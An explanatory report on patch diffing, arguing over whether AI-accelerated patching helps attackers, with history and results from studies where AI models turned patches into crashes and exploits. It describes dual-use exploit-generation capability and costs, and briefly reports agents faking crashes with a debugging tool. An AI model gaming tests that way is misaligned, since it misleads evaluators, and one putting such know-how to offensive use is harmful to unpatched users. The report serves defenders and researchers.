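# Automated Patching and Patch Diffing: Does Fixing Software Faster Help Attackers Exploit It?

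## What a patch reveals, and what it means to automate patching

A security patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow. Vendors publish patches so that users can install them, but attackers can download them too. Anyone who compares the software before and after the change can learn which vulnerability the patch removed. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing, and it is dual-use. Attackers use it to break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch, and defenders use it to work out what an attack would look like and how to block it.

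For about two decades, patch diffing was slow work for a few specialists, and software companies fixed flaws at a pace their customers could more or less keep up with. AI has changed both. In *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, the security journalist Krebs (2026) counted 1,093 fixes in Microsoft's monthly release of 10 November 2026, up from an average of around 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, by the Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), found that AI models can also turn some patches into working attacks within hours. Whether faster patching helps attackers depends a good deal on how a fix gets from the programmer to the user's machine, and on who can read it along the way.

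### The life of one flaw

Lantern is an invented photo viewer. In 2019, one of its programmers writes the routine that reads the caption inside a photo file. The routine sets aside room for 200 characters, then copies in the caption without checking that it fits. Ordinary captions are short, so nothing goes wrong, and the flaw stays in the program for seven years.

On 2 March 2026 a researcher notices the missing check and reports it privately to Lantern's developers. (If attackers had used the flaw before a patch was available, it would have been a zero-day.) By 9 March the developers have a one-line fix that rejects any caption longer than 200 characters. They add it to Lantern's source code, the human-readable text from which they build the program. On 28 March they release a new version. One user's computer installs it overnight, but a hospital that tests every update first and restarts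 its machines only at set times installs it on 8 June.

Once the patch is out, the flaw is an N-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but is still present on unpatched machines. The "N" stands for the number of days since disclosure or patching, and some writers say "one-day" instead. When outsiders can first see the fix depends on whether Lantern's developers keep their source code public, as many projects do.

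| Date | Event | Public source code | Private source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Researcher reports the flaw | Only the researcher and the developers know | Only the researcher and the developers know |
| 9 March | Developers finish the fix | **Anyone can read the fix** | Outsiders see nothing |
| 28 March | Developers release the new version | Users can install it | **Anyone can examine the fix**, and users can install it |
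| 29 March | First user installs it | 20 days after the fix became public | 1 day after |
| 8 June | Hospital installs it | 91 days after | 72 days after |

The last two rows give the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given machine. When the source code is public, the gap opens before most users can install the fix, because the fix appears in the code before it is released as an update.

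The 19 days between fix and release in this example are realistic. Xiao and colleagues studied 18 security fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and found that a median of 19 days passed between a fix appearing in the public source code and the release that included it. They chose Firefox partly because it is close to a best case, since it downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. Some projects keep a fix private until a set date, under an agreement called an embargo.

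### Why a fix points to its flaw

The two versions of Lantern differ in one place. The old version copied the caption, while the new version first checks its length and rejects anything over 200 characters. Even a reader new to Lantern can now tell which routine was faulty and that it failed to rule out captions that were too long. Xiao and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Without it, the same reader would have had to search the whole program, not knowing whether there was a bug to find.

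Developers cannot easily fix a flaw without revealing it, because they have to change how the program behaves at the point where it goes wrong, and anyone can look for that change. They can make the change harder to spot, for instance by shipping it with unrelated ones, and some fixes are harder to interpret than a length check. But vendors usually publish a short advisory with each fix, naming the affected product, the general type of flaw and its severity. Administrators need that information to decide what to install first, but it also narrows an attacker's search.

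Comparing two versions of a program is harder without the source code. Source diffing compares the text that programmers wrote, which has meaningful names and often a note explaining each change. Binary diffing compares compiled programs, and is used when the source code is not available, as with most of Windows. A compiled program is a long series of processor instructions. Software tools can reconstruct something like source code from it, but without the original variable names, types and structure. Instead of a line that mentions captions and 200 characters, the analyst sees the program compare one unlabelled number with another, somewhere in a file that may contain thousands of other changes.

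Dahan (2025), in *Patch Wednesday*, describes how a researcher at Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, did this by hand. The researcher first had to guess which of the updated files held the fix, then compare that file's old and new versions. Most of the differences were routine maintenance, so the researcher had to isolate the ones that concerned security. The researcher then had to understand the cause of the vulnerability, trace how the running program reaches the faulty code, and judge whether the fix was complete. All this could take weeks for one vulnerability. One Windows update in 2025 modified 3,791 functions (self-contained blocks of code) in a single core file, and Dahan's automated tool for finding the relevant one picked the wrong ones, with a stated confidence of 20%.

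So the difficulty of binary diffing happened to protect users by giving them time to install patches. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Figures like these measure time-to-exploit, the time from disclosure or patch release to the first known attack, which is negative if the attack came first. They are an imperfect guide to how hard the technical work was, because an attacker may wait to use a finished exploit or may attack for weeks before anyone notices.

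### From a crash to a campaign

Reports about AI and hacking often confuse three achievements that differ a lot in difficulty. One is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers a vulnerability, usually causing a crash, without giving an attacker control. For Lantern, it would be a photo that crashes the old version but not the new one. A PoC proves that someone has found the right flaw and understands it, and developers constantly use PoCs to check that their fixes work.

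An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be difficult because modern browsers and operating systems contain defences designed to stop a malfunctioning program before an attacker can control it. An exploit has to get past those defences as well as reach the flaw. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, every model produced fewer exploits than crashes.

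To use an exploit in an attack campaign, attackers also have to find machines that run the vulnerable version, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, all of which takes time and money. An exploit built within an hour of a patch's release therefore does not necessarily lead to victims that quickly. As far as anyone can tell, most vulnerabilities are never used in attacks. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs, said that about 95,000 vulnerabilities had been entered in the public CVE catalogue in 2026 by early November. Over the same months, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added 217 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. That figure is a minimum, because the list can include only vulnerabilities whose use in attacks was detected.

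### Patch Tuesday and Exploit Wednesday

Until 2003 Microsoft released each patch when it was ready. *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023), Microsoft's own account, describes those updates as sporadic and hard for IT departments to deploy in time. On 16 July 2003 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. Nine days later a Chinese research group, Xfocus, published information on how to exploit it. According to US court papers, the group had reverse-engineered the patch. On 11 August, 26 days after the patch, the Blaster worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) began to spread through computers that still lacked the patch.

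In October 2003 Microsoft moved to a fixed schedule for releasing patches. For most of the time since, that has meant one large release on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Administrators can plan their testing around it. A finished fix may wait some weeks for the next release, but outsiders cannot read it in the meantime because the source code is private. Microsoft ships patches outside the schedule for the most critical flaws and those already under attack.

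The schedule also lets attackers know in advance when they can start diffing, because every fix in the release comes out at once. The day after is called Exploit Wednesday, for what Dahan describes as a race between attackers looking for the flaws and organisations installing the patches. For many years the name was an exaggeration, because binary diffing took longer than a day.

WannaCry is the case that most defenders remember. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows network file sharing. On 12 May, 59 days later, WannaCry, a worm that used the flaw, began encrypting files on infected computers and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. It reached more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. By the security firm Kaspersky's count, 98% of them ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. In August 2018, about seventeen months after the patch, a variant forced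 the chipmaker TSMC to shut down several factories.

The US National Security Agency built the exploit used in WannaCry before the vulnerability was patched, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. WannaCry is therefore not an example of patch diffing, though people often describe it as one. Blaster is a better example of a patch that led to an attack. WannaCry shows the importance of installing patches, because a good, free patch had been available for two months but did not protect the machines that lacked it.

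### Writing, releasing and installing

"Automated patching" can mean using software to write, release or install a fix with little human work. Programmers, and now AI systems, write the fix. The vendor decides when to build, test and ship a version that contains it. Whoever runs the machine decides when to install that version, or lets an updater install it automatically.

Lantern's dates show why the distinction matters. Writing the fix took 7 days, waiting for a release took 19, and installing it at the hospital took 72, so the hospital's machines had the flaw for 98 days after the researcher's report. Suppose an AI system had written the fix on the first day. The hospital might have been safe a week sooner if the developers had also moved the release forward by a week, but it would have gained nothing if they had kept to 28 March. In that second case, with public source code, the hospital's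 patch gap would have grown from 91 days to 98, because anyone could have read the fix a week before they otherwise could, while the hospital still had to wait for the same release.

Microsoft follows something like this fixed timetable. Its Windows team runs an AI system called MDASH that scans Windows for flaws and filters out false alarms before engineers see them, which shortens the review of each new finding. The main release is still monthly, so the extra fixes are added to it. In May, Microsoft wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that it expected releases to keep growing for some time. In July, the Windows executive Pavan Davuluri told users to expect more security updates in each release, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Microsoft released a record 1,413 fixes in October, according to Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*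 (2026). Customers receive routine fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, however quickly engineers finish them.

Vendors can also speed up releases without changing how they write fixes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recently moved its small point releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. That shortens the wait for a fix that already exists, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

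Better code-writing addresses few of the causes of delay in installing patches. Patches sometimes break things, so organisations test them. Many need a restart, which interrupts work. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or guarantees of uninterrupted service. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, is probably relatively fast, yet Xiao and colleagues report that it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Installation is slower elsewhere. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of sampled enterprise devices had a Windows update installed two weeks after its release, though the report is second-hand, so the number is a rough guide at best.

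Even an urgent patch may not be installed right away. The 10 November release fixed a flaw in the email program Outlook that attackers were already exploiting. CISA ordered US federal agencies to install the fix by the end of the month, as Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*.

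## Three views on whether faster patching helps attackers

Attackers were already using the Outlook flaw when Microsoft fixed it, so they learned nothing new from the patch. Nobody had reported attacks on most of the other thousand or so flaws fixed in the same release, and security researchers disagree about what happens when vendors publish fixes like those faster. Some think each fix reveals a flaw that attackers did not know about. Others think attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and that the harm comes from machines that go without the fix. Some people who study real break-ins doubt that patch diffing causes many of them.

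### Patches arm attackers

Sıla Özeren Hacıoğlu, a research engineer at the company Picus Security, wrote one of the bluntest versions of this argument for The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. "Every patch is a confession," it begins. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A fix shows anyone who compares the two versions what was wrong and where.
2. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take an expert weeks. AI can now do it in hours.
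3. Organisations take weeks to install fixes, and never install some of them.
4. So each fix gives attackers a way into every machine that lacks it, and vendors who publish more fixes, sooner, give them more ways in.

Hacıoğlu cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches as evidence that patches are installed slowly. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days the year before, and completely fixed only 26% of such flaws. Hacıoğlu also relies on the AI tests by Xiao and colleagues, but wrongly says that Anthropic's public models built exploits with their safeguards turned on. Xiao and colleagues had turned the safeguards off, so the tests don't show what an ordinary customer could have got out of those models.

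Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the security training company PentesterLab, argues that AI has made patches much easier to read. Reading one used to take experience and hours of patience, so most people never tried. Now it takes minutes to find the relevant change and seconds to have a model explain it, and asking again if the explanation is wrong takes almost no effort. Some developers used to bury security fixes among renamed variables and reformatted code, expecting human readers to give up after a few thousand lines. Nyffenegger doubts that this still works, since language models don't get tired. In a paper for the Cloud Security Alliance and the SANS Institute, two security industry bodies, Gadi Evron and Robert T. Lee similarly call each patch "an exploit blueprint" (quoted in Spinnaker Support's *The Risk Window Has Collapsed*, 2026).

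Hacıoğlu's conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that attackers would not have known about the flaw without the patch. If they would have found it by other means within the same few weeks, the patch gave them only a short head start, and it fixed the flaw on every machine that installed it.

The risk from a patch also depends on when developers find the flaw. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin distinguishes flaws in released software from flaws that developers catch before release. Fixing a flaw before release exposes nobody, because no user runs the faulty version, whereas fixing one in released software exposes everyone who is slow to update and the owners of older devices that cannot take updates. AI tools are now finding a large backlog of flaws in released software, so the argument that patches help attackers is stronger now than it would be once developers routinely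 scan new code before release.

Hacıoğlu does not want vendors to stop patching, but calls trying to patch faster "a losing proposition" for their customers, because they have to test updates and keep their systems running. Hacıoğlu advises customers to check whether their other defences, such as firewalls and limits on what each program may do, would stop an attack on machines they have not yet patched. Picus sells tools for doing this.

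### Faster patching protects

Mozilla drew a far more cheerful conclusion from the same technology. In April 2026 it released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the Anthropic models that Xiao and colleagues tested, had helped to find. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". The case for fast patching, put together from Holley and others, is this:

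1. The flaw is in the software whether or not anyone publishes a fix.
2. Attackers have AI too, and will find the flaw without the patch.
3. A program contains a finite number of flaws, so each one that developers remove leaves attackers with fewer.
4. Most attacks use known flaws on machines whose owners have not installed the fix, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes.
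5. So developers should fix all the flaws they can, as fast as they can, and everyone else should concentrate on getting the fixes installed.

Holley argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work finding it, while defenders had to find them all, using automated tools that missed many of the flaws an expert would spot. Mozilla has so far found no kind of vulnerability that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot. If that holds, defenders can search everywhere at low cost, and an attacker's months of work lose much of their value. Holley warns, however, that if AI writes so much of a program that people can no longer understand it, its bugs may get more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

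Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, has supplied some evidence that attackers don't need a patch to find a bug. In a message that Tom's Hardware reported, he wrote that bugs AI detects are "pretty much by definition not secret". According to the kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find such bugs simultaneously, "often on the same day". Torvalds was complaining about duplicate reports on an overloaded mailing list, not making a claim about attackers. Still, if honest researchers with the same tools keep finding the same bugs, attackers with those tools can presumably find them too.

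Chauvin has a simple model of why AI should favour defenders in the long run. An attacker's usable zero-days are the flaws that the attacker has found and defenders have not. When people search by hand, each side covers a small and mostly different part of the code, so nearly all the flaws the attacker finds stay usable. If AI lets defenders find almost every flaw, the attacker has almost no usable zero-days left.

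The years in between look less comfortable. Imagine a program with 1,000 flaws, in which attackers and defenders each find the same share, independently of one another, and defenders patch everything they find:

| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Of these, defenders also find | Zero-days left to attackers | Patches published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
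| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 | 900 |

When each side finds half the flaws, attackers have nearly three times as many zero-days as they started with, and the number falls below its starting level only when each side finds more than 90%. Real defenders may do better. They can search first, as Mozilla did, and Chauvin expects two sides using the same AI model to find many of the same flaws. Chauvin roughly estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have together found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code that Mythos has reviewed.

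People who think patches help attackers worry about the last column of the table. The number of published patches rises with every row, and attackers can read each patch before some users have installed it. Chauvin accepts this, and predicts that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because users install patches slowly.

The case for fast patching depends on users installing the patches. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches "and push those patches out to users quickly". Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. National Technology's *NCSC urges organisations to prepare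 for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* reports that the NCSC also advises them to "update by default", with automatic updates wherever possible. The NCSC concedes that this will not help with old systems that no longer receive updates, which their owners will have to replace or protect another way.

### Patch diffing matters less than claimed

Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, argues that vulnerability research is not what holds most attackers back. Saxe and others who play down the danger reason roughly as follows:

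1. Professional attackers often use a flaw before any patch for it exists, so they did not learn of it from the patch.
2. Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, patched or not.
3. Writing the exploit is one step of an attack among many, and plenty of attacks need no exploit at all.
4. So making patch diffing faster adds little to the number of successful attacks.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, reports that 56.4% of the vulnerabilities linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because attackers were already using them. e2e-assure's *Mythos Defence* cites a Mandiant figure for that year that puts the mean time-to-exploit at about minus seven days. Attackers who struck before a patch existed can't have learned from it, though later attackers may have. Early attacks look less common across all targets. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Patrick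 Garrity (2026) found signs of attack on or before the day of publication for about 23% of vulnerabilities newly exploited in the first half of 2026. For the other three-quarters or so, the first known attack came later, when a patch could have helped the attackers.

Garrity also has the best figures on how rarely attackers exploit vulnerabilities. For every hundred vulnerabilities published in those six months, VulnCheck added 1.4 to its list of exploited ones, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities Garrity examined that AI had helped to discover, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for vulnerabilities in general. If fixing flaws in bulk with AI were helping attackers, one might expect a higher rate. Garrity concludes that AI's capabilities "have been overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but also reports that attacks are starting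 sooner after publication than they did in 2025. The count stops at the end of June, and attacks often begin months or years after a vulnerability becomes public, so it can't rule out a later rise.

Root Evidence and Chauvin give different explanations for why attackers leave so many vulnerabilities unused. Root Evidence's *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality* argues that criminals after money already have more working exploits and exposed targets than they need, so new exploits would mostly go to waste, even with AI. Chauvin thinks attackers are short of labour. In 2025, about 4,000 new vulnerabilities were rated critical, while CISA added around 240 to its list of exploited ones, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Chauvin attributes most of that gap to attackers not having had the time, and expects AI to close it. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but as exploits get easier to produce, the share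 of vulnerabilities that attackers use should stay low if Root Evidence is right and climb if Chauvin is.

The objection that an exploit is only a small part of the work is older than today's AI. In Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), Robert Graham responded to an academic paper that claimed to generate exploits from patches automatically. Graham counted five steps between a patch and a fully working exploit, and said the paper had automated only the quickest one. But Graham thought that even then, somebody probably had a working exploit for a major new vulnerability within 24 hours of the patch, without the new software.

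AI models have since taken on far more of those steps. Graham's objection now applies only to the work of running a campaign once the exploit exists. Xiao and colleagues accept this, but argue that exploit development was the step most held up by a shortage of experts. Saxe's claim is about "most attacker constituencies", so there may still be some groups that lack that expertise and would attack more if they had it. Attackers also have other ways in. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, lists stolen passwords, phishing and poorly divided networks among the problems that do more damage to most organisations than anything Mythos might find. But the list also includes known vulnerabilities, which are what patch diffing produces exploits for.

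### People who hold more than one of these views

Few of these writers hold only one of the three views. Many accept that a patch shows attackers where to look and still recommend patching faster. Xiao and colleagues, who called the patch a roadmap, advise defenders to install patches faster. As a more lasting remedy, they would reduce the number of bugs by moving critical code to programming languages that rule out common memory errors and by building in defences that block whole classes of exploit. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI want vendors to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to release them sooner. They explicitly make no claim about whether attack or defence gains overall. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, Evron and Lee, who called patches blueprints,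 tell companies to find and fix flaws with AI and to reconsider how much downtime they will accept for patching.

Nyffenegger believes that defenders still have the edge, because they can improve their code every week and regularly break attacks that depend on several flaws at once. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck sees no conflict between the claims that attackers exploit few flaws and that patches can help them, and both can be true if attackers choose their few targets well. MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports the small share of flaws that attackers used, alongside Condon's warning that attackers will quickly reverse-engineer patches for network equipment.

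Hardly anyone concludes that vendors should fix fewer flaws. The practical disagreements are over how much effort customers should put into patching rather than other defences, how vendors should publish fixes, and who should have access to the AI.

### The questions in dispute

All sides agree that AI can sometimes turn patches into exploits. They disagree about how often it gets past a crash to a working exploit, how much worse it does without source code, and whether an attacker needs a restricted model or can use an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. If success takes a restricted model and expert help, only a few capable groups can exploit patches this way, but a great many people can if a cheap public model is enough.

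Attackers have started to build tools that turn patches into exploits. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google uncovered an AI framework designed to do this. It is harder to establish how many victims such tools account for, because an attack that begins two days after a patch may come from someone who read the patch, found the flaw independently, or copied a published exploit.

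**Does total exposure rise or fall?** Each fix protects the machines that install it and may temporarily endanger those that haven't. The net effect depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found anyway, how soon, and how long the remaining machines take to install the fixes. People who want faster patching and people who fear it often cite the same figures on slow installation because both arguments rely on them.

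**Would it help to hide fixes or time them differently?** Nyffenegger asks whether developers need "cover stories", such as presenting a security fix as a routine clean-up. This could work only if attackers need the fix to find the flaw, and they may not. Simon Willison's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) and Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) both relay a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language, that an AI agent can find a bug given only a rough idea of where it is. If so, disguising the code change achieves little once people hear about the bug, and the patch contributes less to the attacks that follow.

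**Can defence be separated from attack?** Mindplex's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* quotes a statement that the same improvements make the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* also expects AI hacking to benefit both sides, but doesn't claim to know how much each will gain. Chauvin points out that a working exploit can help defenders too, by showing developers how serious a bug is and helping organisations with thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities decide which to fix first. Chauvin still thinks that AI exploit-writing will mostly favour attackers.

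Security companies were doing both kinds of work long before they had AI. Graham was writing detection rules for a product that blocks network attacks when the flaw behind the Blaster worm was discovered. The researchers who found it refused to publish the details, so Graham could not at first write a rule for it. Graham's team compared the patched and unpatched versions of Windows, built their own exploit, and used it to write the rule. The exploit information that Xfocus published came from the same patch.

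## How well software and AI turn patches into exploits in tests

Graham's team built its exploit by hand. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could do part of that work. As far as they knew, nobody had publicly demonstrated this before. Researchers have run similar experiments many times since, recently using AI models instead of purpose-built analysis programs. Reported success rates range from zero to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers start with (a description, a source-code patch or only two compiled programs) and whether they count a crash as success or require a working exploit.

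### The 2008 experiment

Brumley and colleagues defined the software's task as finding an input x that makes the vulnerable program P do something unsafe but leaves the patched program P′ safe. In symbols, φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe, where φ is a rule, chosen by whoever runs the test, that defines which behaviour counts as unsafe.

The method handled one common kind of patch, which adds a missing check. Lantern's fix is of this kind, so a photo that fails the new version's length check will probably trigger the flaw in the old version. If Lantern's developers had instead made more room for the caption, the method would have had no check to work from.

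The team tried five Microsoft programs, using only the compiled versions, and produced what it called an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes. The fastest took under 30 seconds, including the time to compare the two versions. For three of the five, the team knew of no published exploit.

But the team called any input that broke the rule an exploit, and the rule could be as loose as "the program must not crash". One of the five inputs let an outsider read protected files on a web server. Another froze the whole computer. The other three at first only crashed a program. Those attacks needed the program's memory to be arranged in one particular way, and the arrangement changes with each launch, so the researchers gained control only after repeated launches. If an exploit has to give an attacker access or control, four of the five qualify, and the freeze is a proof of concept.

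Brumley and colleagues concluded that people who have received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit", and proposed ways to stop attackers reading patches before users can install them. Graham replied on the Errata Security blog that their software had not produced working exploits. It had automated the one quick step, which was working out which values would make the old code fail once they reached it. Graham found it much harder to build a file or network message that carries those values to the faulty code. Using the failure to take control was easy about half the time, but could otherwise take days because of the operating system's defences. An exploit for one version of a program also often needed changes to work on another.

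Graham was a little unfair, since the crashed browser and the frozen computer were real effects on real programs. But in most cases the researchers had given their software an ordinary web page, image or network message to start from, which completed much of the step Graham considered hardest. Graham was also right about what an attacker would care about most, because the software could only handle unpredictable memory by trying repeatedly.

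The complaint still applies, and Brumley now makes it too. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that existing security tests of AI models "treat a crash as exploitation success".

### Exploits from a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser and act on the results. The test used 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, most of them in websites and web applications. For each one, the agent received the public CVE entry, a written description of the vulnerability, instead of a patch.

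Using OpenAI's GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time, at about $8.80 per success. Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none.

The 87% figure is weak evidence about patch diffing. A CVE entry describes the flaw in words, whereas a diff shows only the changed code, and the reader has to work out why it changed. The agent could also search the web, where other people may already have published an attack. Lee and Brumley also point out that exploiting a flaw in a web application often takes a single step, while exploiting one in a browser or an operating system takes several.

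When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 vulnerabilities. It had identified the right flaw in five cases, so the descriptions helped with more than finding the flaw.

### From a patch to a crash

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers to demonstrate attacks on the kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the patch and the source code from just before it, and had to write a program that crashed the unpatched kernel. The agent had no internet access.

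OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max managed this for 56 of the 100 flaws in one run and 52 in a second. Retrying the failures brought the total to 64, after which more retries stopped helping. The average case, including failures, took 19 minutes and cost $4. Pu and colleagues checked the successful cases by hand to confirm that the crash came from the right flaw. They also counted four cases as failures because an agent had used a debugging tool to fake a crash.

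The agent did much worse on flaws that depend on two things happening at almost the same time. It crashed the kernel for 7 of those 24 flaws, compared with 49 of the other 76. It did only slightly worse on flaws patched after the model's training data ended (52%) than on older ones (59%), and the difference is small enough to be chance. So the model was probably not just reproducing published attacks from its training data. However, people had already exploited every flaw in the set, while an ordinary month of kernel fixes would include many for flaws that nobody can exploit.

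In *Pocevolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tested easier targets, 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, to learn what anyone could do with a fix before a public report explains it. Among 26,803 published vulnerabilities whose fixes they could retrieve, 97.1% had a fix in public code before the CVE entry came out, with a median gap of 18 days.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, produced a working proof of concept for 19.5% of the flaws on its own. With an existing exploit-generation tool and a system that learns from failed attempts, it reached 58.4%. Qwen3.7-Plus, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 77.9% without that help and 85.3% at best. Switching to the newer model therefore raised the success rate more than adding both aids to GPT-4o-mini did. The average cost ranged from 3 to 25 cents per flaw.

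Tran and colleagues call these results "proof-of-concept exploits", and how dangerous they are depends on the flaw. In about three-quarters of the cases, triggering the flaw corrupts a program's data or makes the program hang, without giving anyone control. But 41 of the 190 flaws let an outsider run commands or code, so someone who can trigger one of those has little left to do to exploit it. Some of the flaws are years old, so the models may have seen accounts of them in training.

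### From a patch to a working exploit

Xiao and colleagues tested AI models on the whole process of turning a patch into an exploit, in two experiments that Anthropic published in June 2026. One experiment used 18 patches to the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The models received the source-code diff, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the old and new versions. They had no internet access and did not see the advisory. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written to check each fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

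Six Anthropic models each had three trials per patch to produce a proof of concept that crashed the old version but not the new one. For each flaw a model triggered, it had three more trials to turn its proof of concept into an exploit. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that web code should never be able to reach, again on the old version only.

The other experiment used 21 Windows kernel patches from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Without source code, the models worked from the old and new compiled files, code that software had reconstructed from the old file, a list of the functions that had changed, Microsoft's advisory, and the debug symbols Microsoft publishes, which give the names of functions.

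The models attacked a live copy of Windows from an account with few privileges. A proof of concept had to crash the machine, and an exploit had to raise the account to SYSTEM, which has full control of the computer. The researchers re-ran each result on a fresh machine, and another AI model checked it for cheating.

| | Firefox engine, 18 patches | Windows kernel, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Source code available | Yes | No |
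| Mythos Preview: proofs of concept | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first and last of these | 12 minutes; about 3 hours | 31 minutes; under 6 hours |
| **Mythos Preview: exploits** | **8** | **8** |
| Opus 4.8: proofs of concept | 11 | 15 |
| **Opus 4.8: exploits** | **2** | **0** |

Claude Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model in the study, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at causing crashes but much worse at writing exploits. On Windows, it built several parts of an exploit but could not combine them. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each wrote one exploit for Firefox, but only Mythos Preview wrote any for Windows.

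Mythos Preview was also more dependable than Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. In 50 trials on each Firefox patch, it produced a proof of concept every time for 7 of the 18 patches, while the two Opus models each did so for one.

The public models were also improving fast. Opus 4.5 produced proofs of concept for 2 of the Firefox patches, and Opus 4.8 produced them for 11.

The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model usage fees, and the eight exploits cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Microsoft based those ratings on what human researchers could do, and administrators use them to decide which patches can wait.

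Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These times count only the fastest successful trial for each patch and assume that work on every patch starts at the same time, so working through the patches one by one would take longer.

Xiao and colleagues also say that one person can now turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", for a few thousand dollars. Their results don't quite support that, because fewer than half the patches led to an exploit and some exploits took longer than an afternoon. The Windows attempts cost about $750 per patch. At that rate, trying all 1,093 fixes in Microsoft's November release would cost about $800,000, although a sensible attacker would try only the promising ones.

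### How far the results carry over to real attacks

The researchers ran both experiments with the models' safeguards off. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) also ran most of their exploit-writing tests without safety filters, then turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had taken any action. But Wang and colleagues used their ordinary instructions and did not try to trick the filters, which a determined attacker would do.

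The Firefox test ran the browser's engine by itself. In the full browser, another barrier confines the engine, so an attacker who took it over would usually need at least one more exploit to reach the rest of the computer. The 21 Windows flaws were all local, so an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine to use them. Criminals value such flaws because they turn limited access into full control, but none of the 21 would let a worm like WannaCry into a computer from the network.

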